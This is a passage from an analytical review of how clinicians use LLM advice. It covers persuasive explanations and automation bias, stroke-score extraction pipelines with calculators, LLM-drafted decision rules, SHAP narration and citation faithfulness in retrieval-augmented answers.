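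The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70% of her patients correctly, and is as accurate on the patients the LLM gets wrong as on those it gets right. When the LLM gives her a diagnosis without reasons, she adopts it for half of her patients and uses her own judgement for the rest. When it adds fluent reasons that are equally convincing for right and wrong diagnoses, she adopts its diagnosis for 80% of her patients. The last column of the table covers reasons that help her tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

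| | Diagnosis only | With persuasive reasons | With reasons that expose errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses she adopts | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong diagnoses she adopts | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Her accuracy when the LLM is right | 85% | 94% | 97% |
| Her accuracy when the LLM is wrong | 35% | 14% | 49% |
| **Her overall accuracy if the LLM is right for 90% of patients** | **80%** | **86%** | **92%** |
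| **Her overall accuracy if the LLM is right for 50% of patients** | **60%** | **54%** | **73%** |

The persuasive reasons contain no information about whether the diagnosis is right. They only make her copy the LLM more often. If she adopts a share f of its diagnoses regardless of quality, the LLM's accuracy is a and her own is d, then

her accuracy with advice = f × a + (1 − f) × d

A higher f therefore raises the clinician's accuracy when the LLM is more accurate than she is, and lowers it when the LLM is less accurate. Even when it helps on average, it makes her more likely to be wrong about some patients. If the LLM is right for 90% of patients, persuasion raises her accuracy on those patients by 9 percentage points and lowers it on the other 10% by 21 points.

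The lay people's results fit this pattern. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding written reasons added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people kept reacting the same way, the reasons would do more harm than good once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 58%. Xu and colleagues' classifier was right 83% of the time, so the reasons helped overall.

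A reason can expose an error whether or not it is faithful. "Because she already takes apixaban" would alert the doctor to a mistake on the medication list because it is faithful. An LLM defending a wrong diagnosis might instead give a visibly bad medical argument, which could be enough for the doctor to catch the error. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning apparently made radiologists a little more likely to adopt right diagnoses and no less likely to adopt wrong ones, so its effect did not match the last column.

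### Trials with wrong LLM advice

Several trials have studied over-reliance on LLMs, but most don't vary the explanation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tests whether AI-trained physicians are less accurate with LLM advice that contains errors than with error-free advice. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 participants in two groups in the summer of 2025. This is probably the trial that Ashoo describes. The trial provides strong evidence that wrong advice misleads even doctors trained in AI, but it can't show whether different explanations would have protected them. Sheikh, Alizai and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, in a trial with 72 physicians, but they varied a behavioural nudge intended to make physicians more critical, rather than the explanation.

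In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians tried each case again after seeing an LLM's answer, and a third time after seeing its chain of thought and analysis. When the LLM's answer was biased, the second attempt was often no better than the first, or worse, and the chain of thought did not reduce this effect. The odds ratio for the third attempt was 54, but the interval, from 7 to 6,921, is too wide to show how large the effect is. The study also groups unchanged answers with worse ones, although some physicians who kept their answers may have sensibly ignored the LLM.

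The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Doctors can also rely on an LLM too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to use either an LLM alongside their usual resources or the usual resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so many of the physicians who had the LLM must have had access to a better answer and not used it.

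Doctors may not read much of what an LLM writes. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases. The clinicians typically scanned the output for a single cue that confirmed what they thought, then moved on. They engaged more critically when the interface showed the reasoning as a diagram or when they had to address the LLM as a specialist. If most doctors read this way, even a faithful explanation could have little effect on their decisions when it is presented as a block of text.

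### Satisfaction as a measure of quality

Asking doctors whether they like an answer is much easier than measuring what they do with it. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether satisfaction is a good substitute. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital supplied 50 dilemmas from their own practice. For half of the dilemmas, the physicians questioned GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence themselves and rated the answers. For the other half, they rated answers without knowing whether one of these LLMs or a human researcher had written them.

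The median rating of the LLMs' answers was 4 out of 5 in both halves. The physicians rated the human answers slightly higher for reliability and clarity, but not significantly higher overall. Their satisfaction had little to do with the quality of the references. About 65% of GPT-o1's references were made up and none of OpenEvidence's were, but the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence.

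Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias, but their study can't establish it, because it didn't record decisions or check whether the medical advice was right. A doctor could reasonably like a correct answer with bad references. The study could also have missed a modest link, since it had five physicians who gave mostly similar ratings. It is still good evidence that a satisfied doctor hasn't necessarily checked the sources.

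People's preferences for particular kinds of explanation are also weak evidence that those explanations help. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a scenario study with physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal explanations, which give the cause of a result, and mechanistic ones, which describe how it comes about. The stand-ins for patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. This finding could help a hospital decide how to talk to patients, but people can like a counterfactual explanation that is wrong about the model.

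In Hou and Wang's survey, 18 of the 32 clinicians agreed that GPT-4's written reasons increased their confidence, a larger number than for any other kind of explanation. Higher confidence is useful only if it is warranted. Physicians' ratings of LLM answers, such as those Afolabi and colleagues collected, have the same problem because they measure what physicians find convincing.

### Written cases and real patients

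Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are prepared descriptions of a patient, or single images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the same observation about randomised studies of LLM diagnostic support in general. With a vignette, the doctor can't examine the patient, ask another question or wait a day to see what happens, which are the usual ways to find out that advice is wrong. The doctors in Xu and colleagues' study didn't even have the patient's age. Vignettes may therefore exaggerate how easily an LLM misleads doctors. But participants usually know their decisions are being studied, and may check the advice more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

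The researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of their last 40 suggestions wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, as the paper acknowledges. When advice is always correct, anything that makes clinicians follow it more often raises their accuracy, so the study can't distinguish a good explanation from a merely persuasive one.

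We also can't learn much about clinicians' habits from a few hours with an unfamiliar tool. A doctor who has seen an LLM give 200 good answers in a row may stop reading the reasons. Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4 and Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, both far weaker than the best systems of December 2026. Better models would make copying their answers safer on average, but would also give doctors less practice at catching errors.

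Even trials of doctors supervising an LLM can miss errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from the LLM AMIE. The study concludes that cardiologists usually catch these hallucinations, and that cardiologists and AMIE together make fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed and reported, so the true rate could be higher.

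None of these experiments compared doctors using an LLM with doctors using a readable tool such as the stroke score. For atrial fibrillation, such a trial could randomly give doctors the score, an LLM's advice without reasons, or the same advice with reasons. Some records would contain a planted error, such as apixaban on the medication list of a patient who has never taken it. The researchers would count correct prescriptions separately for records with and without errors. If the LLM's reasons raised accuracy only on the records without errors, doctors would be finding the advice more convincing without getting better at catching mistakes.

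## Systems that combine an LLM with a readable tool

A hospital can use an LLM for one part of a job and a readable tool, such as the stroke score, for the rest. How much a doctor can verify depends on which part the LLM does.

### The LLM reads the record and a calculator adds the points

Finding the facts for a stroke score in a long patient record takes longer than adding up the score. An LLM can read the record and fill in the items, and an ordinary program can then compute the score. The doctor can check each item against the record and add up the score by hand, so the only step that stays opaque is how the LLM gets the items from the text.

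Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, tested this arrangement on real records from a Berlin heart centre. The LLM read a discharge letter for each of 179 patients treated for atrial fibrillation, and two letters and the reports of three heart examinations for each of 76 patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The systems computed CHA₂DS₂-VASc (the older stroke score), HAS-BLED (a point score for bleeding) and EuroSCORE II (a logistic regression that predicts death after heart surgery).

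Two cardiologists set the reference standard by independently working out every item from the same documents, without seeing the treating physicians' scores. A third settled disagreements. Six LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then did the task in three ways. The table gives averages across the LLMs and scores. Agreement is measured on the patient's risk category, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance.

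| Source of the score | Agreement with the reference | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| LLM alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| LLM given passages from publications, program computes | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| LLM given experts' definitions, program computes | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The error column mixes points with percentage points of risk, so agreement is the better guide.

The program mattered most for EuroSCORE II. Working alone, five of the six LLMs calculated a EuroSCORE II that matched the items they had just listed in at most 15.8% of cases. They added up the stroke score correctly more than 97% of the time, so most of the improvement there must have come from better extraction. An LLM alone often gave a HAS-BLED point for hypertension to patients whose blood pressure was under control, although the score requires a systolic pressure above 160. With the experts' definitions,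 the share of correct HAS-BLED items rose from 93.0% to 99.3%. Doctors can read these definitions and object to specific instructions, such as inferring diabetes from a recent blood test even if nobody had written down the diagnosis.

Most of the remaining errors were in items that need judgement, such as how far a patient's symptoms limit daily activity. The cardiologists also agreed least about these items.

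The comparison with physicians is weaker than it looks because their scores came from routine letters, and some may have been copied from earlier scores. Only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation had a documented HAS-BLED score. The study therefore shows that the pipeline beat routine documentation, which is useful, but a physician who carefully applied the definitions might do much better. The treating physicians may also have known things that weren't in the documents. Roeschl and colleagues reply that unwritten risk factors would have raised the physicians' scores, which were too low on average.

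With DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline found that 11 of the 142 patients with a documented stroke score had at least 2 points, contrary to their physicians' assessment. The study treats all 11 as clear candidates for an anticoagulant. But the European guideline of the time set the threshold at 3 for women, so the case is less clear for any women among them.

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs with and without a calculator. Eleven LLMs read 30 invented cases and assigned risk categories using SCORE2, a European formula for the 10-year risk of a first cardiovascular event. The LLMs extracted the inputs almost perfectly. In the 20 cases where the formula applied, agreement between their categories and those of a cardiologists' panel ranged from 0.15 to 0.61. When the researchers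 put the same extracted values into a spreadsheet calculator, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its own risk estimate in only 15 of 40 outputs. The prompt left out the formula and its thresholds, so the test partly measured memory. LLMs that could look them up would probably do better.

### Tracing one wrong stroke

Suppose a 68-year-old man has atrial fibrillation and no risk factors for stroke except his age. The calculator gives him 1 point for age, so his doctor should consider an anticoagulant. But an old emergency note in his record reads "stroke excluded", and the LLM wrongly records an earlier stroke. The calculator then adds 2 points, and at his new total of 3, an anticoagulant is recommended.

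The doctor sees a short list with 1 point for age, 2 for an earlier stroke and 0 for everything else. She knows that the patient has never had a stroke, so she removes that item and the total falls from 3 to 1. She can correct the score without knowing why the LLM misread the note. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* describes a system of this kind, in which the user can ask the LLM to change one item of the stroke score and see the effect. A hospital could also check the strokes that the LLM extracts against a few hundred charts to measure how often it is wrong.

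If the LLM makes the same mistake while writing free text, it might recommend an anticoagulant "in view of his high stroke risk", which sounds reasonable but doesn't mention an earlier stroke. Even if it did, the doctor couldn't work out what the advice would have been without the stroke. She would have to correct the record and ask again, and the new answer might differ partly by chance.

A stroke that the LLM misses is harder to catch because it appears as one more zero in the list. But the list always has a line for stroke, whereas a paragraph may not mention it.

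The calculator also limits what can influence the result. The stroke score has no item for current drugs, so the apixaban on the 76-year-old's medication list could affect the result only by changing a value the LLM extracts. If the LLM inferred from the drug that she had once had a clot, the doctor would see 2 unexpected points.

Banning all inferences like this would also rule out correct ones. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a man whose notes listed atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The paper's LLM failed to infer that he had high cholesterol, so he got 4 points instead of 5 on the HEART score, which doctors use for chest pain. The full system got 86.7% of 1,100 calculations right, compared with 69.5% when the same small LLM, Qwen3-8B, answered without calculators.

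Of the 146 errors, 80 came from extraction and 66 arose after it, mostly in the calculators, which GPT-5.5 had written. One calculator searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and gave an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The mistake would recur for every patient on hydrocortisone, but anyone who read the code could fix it for all of them at once. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) also found errors among the 55 calculators published with the original version of MedCalc-Bench when it compared them with their clinical sources.

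### The LLM drafts rules and clinicians review them

An LLM can also write the tool itself. Once clinicians have approved the tool's rules, the LLM plays no part in decisions about patients, so it matters much less that nobody can follow how the LLM wrote them. But the clinicians have to notice any errors or omissions in the rules.

*Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM-written rules with those of PiMS, an Australian system for monitoring patients with COVID-19. Senior clinicians wrote the 41 PiMS rules, which sort patients into red (high risk), amber, green (low risk) or uncertain. The researchers ran the LLMs' rules on data from 109 patients and counted how often the results matched those of PiMS in 3,277 assessments.

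When the prompt didn't specify which facts about the patient to use, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly wrote rules that could not run on the data, some of them about curfews and the size of gatherings. Only 6 of the 20 most promising rule sets were usable, and they matched PiMS in 2% to 26% of assessments.

The researchers then listed the facts in the prompt, tried six styles of prompting on eight models, and repeated each combination ten times. Average agreement with PiMS ranged from 31.6% for Gemini when it was told to act as a clinician to 81.7% for Grok-4 when it wrote a clinical protocol and then turned it into code. Single attempts varied far more. Claude 4 Sonnet's best rule set matched PiMS in 88% of assessments and its worst in 2%. All eight models are well behind the best systems of December 2026.

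Most of the drafts were short, with a median of 4 to 9 rules for every model except Claude 4 Sonnet, which had 27. Sivasothy and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of rules and count the short drafts as worse. Short rule sets are easier to read, but the problem is what they leave out. Some drafts failed to mark incomplete data as uncertain, so a patient who hadn't reported an oxygen level could have received a colour anyway. A missing rule is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong threshold because nothing on the page points to it.

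The study concludes that LLMs can provide a feasible first draft and save clinicians time. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure any time saved, because no clinician corrected a draft. It also treated PiMS's output as correct, although nurses could overrule PiMS when they reviewed each patient's data.

### The LLM puts another model's attributions into words

In a third arrangement, a conventional model predicts the risk, a method such as SHAP assigns each input a share of the prediction, and the LLM puts the numbers into prose. Unlike GPT-4 in Hou and Wang's survey, the LLM has numbers from the model it is explaining, and a doctor or a program can check each sentence against them. But the predicting model may still be opaque, and the limits of SHAP also apply to the prose.

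Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, tested whether giving an LLM a predicted risk and its SHAP values improves the LLM's clinical reports. A boosted-tree model predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.829. GPT-4o then wrote reports on 120 admissions, covering the patient's risk factors, further tests and treatment. GPT-4o received the patient's data alone, the data with the predicted risk, or the data with both the risk and the SHAP values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the reports from 0 to 100.

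| Prompt | Data only | Data and risk | Data, risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed instructions | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

The risk and SHAP values together added between 1.2 and 5.3 points. Without either, changing from the simplest prompt to the conversation added about 20 points.

Claude's scores had agreed almost perfectly with clinicians' scores on an earlier set of 90 reports, but that set mixed all three prompts. Raters who can tell a very good report from a poor one will show high agreement even if their scores differ by a point or two. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that Claude's scores can reliably measure gains as small as 1.2 points.

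The scores also measure the quality of the reports, and the study didn't test whether the text described the SHAP values correctly or whether it changed any clinician's decision. In one example, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini named the same main risk factors, but GPT-5 mini added possible causes and mechanisms. Suppose SHAP shows that a high lactate level raised the predicted risk, and the LLM adds that sepsis probably caused the high lactate. The statement about sepsis comes from the LLM and doesn't describe the boosted trees, but readers can easily confuse the two kinds of statement in fluent prose.

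Another weak point is the step before the LLM. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, predicted poor pain control after surgery in 197 patients and used an LLM only to explain the results. They computed "SHAP-inspired" values by shuffling one input at a time and recording the change in the prediction. In the earlier meningitis example, under the rule that requires both findings, this method would give fever a value of 0.5 on average, while its Shapley value is 0.375. An LLM could report either number accurately without the doctor knowing which kind it was.

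In *XAI4LLM*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT itself to predict heart disease and included information from conventional models' attributions in the prompt. The attributions describe the conventional models, and ChatGPT's predictions may not reflect them.

A hospital could avoid much of this trouble by having the LLM describe a regression or an additive model, whose terms are exact. Readers could then check every number in the LLM's text against a term in the model.

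### The LLM answers from documents and cites them

The last arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes how software usually cuts guidelines or papers into short passages, finds those closest to the question, and gives them to the LLM, which writes an answer based on them. Citations let the doctor open the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision.

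Fabricated citations are becoming rare in systems that search. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations from AI agents working on biomedical research questions and found that about 0.7% were fabricated. But 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim they were cited for. An LLM judged support from titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text.

Cited sources support the text much less well in the answers that most patients see. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews above the search results. After correcting for the errors of their automatic checker, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements citing them. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. How well the sources supported an overview was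 unrelated to its accuracy by physicians' criteria.

A stricter approach makes the LLM quote the source word for word, so that the doctor needn't search a long document. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 LLMs on 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figure for full support was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the best model. Most failures were partial; for instance, a quotation might cover only part of a claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, Claude Opus 5's figure rose to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of its claims, but a doctor reading only the quotations could not have confirmed many of them.

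Even a citation that fully supports a claim doesn't show how the LLM reached that claim. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) give the example of an LLM that recalls a drug interaction from its training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. They also traced how citations arise inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, when it answers simple factual questions. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on the same name appearing in both the question and the document.

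Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested citations by changing the retrieved text, using general questions and small Qwen2.5-7B models. They copied four words of a model's answer into a retrieved passage that it had not cited, then asked the question again. On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the untrained baseline moved its citation to the altered passage for about 14% of claims, although the original source was still there. In one case, it cited the plot of a Batman cartoon for the name of a film actor. The test shows that a few matching words can change which passage a model cites. Khan and Bhuyan call such citations unfaithful, but that may be too strong, because the altered passage now contained part of the answer and the model could have used it.

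For some decisions, a doctor doesn't need to know where an LLM's answer came from, because she can check it herself. If the answer is that European guidelines recommend an anticoagulant from 2 points, she can confirm this in the guideline, and it doesn't matter whether the LLM took the number from there or from memory. She can check a maximum dose or a known drug interaction in the same way.

Advice about a particular patient is harder to check this way, because the doctor also needs to know what the LLM left out. In the bleeding-ulcer case, doctors themselves disagreed, and an LLM could probably have found respectable sources both for restarting the anticoagulant and for waiting. If it had recommended restarting for a bad reason, it could have cited only the sources in favour, all of them correctly. The doctor would have had to search the literature herself to find the sources for waiting.
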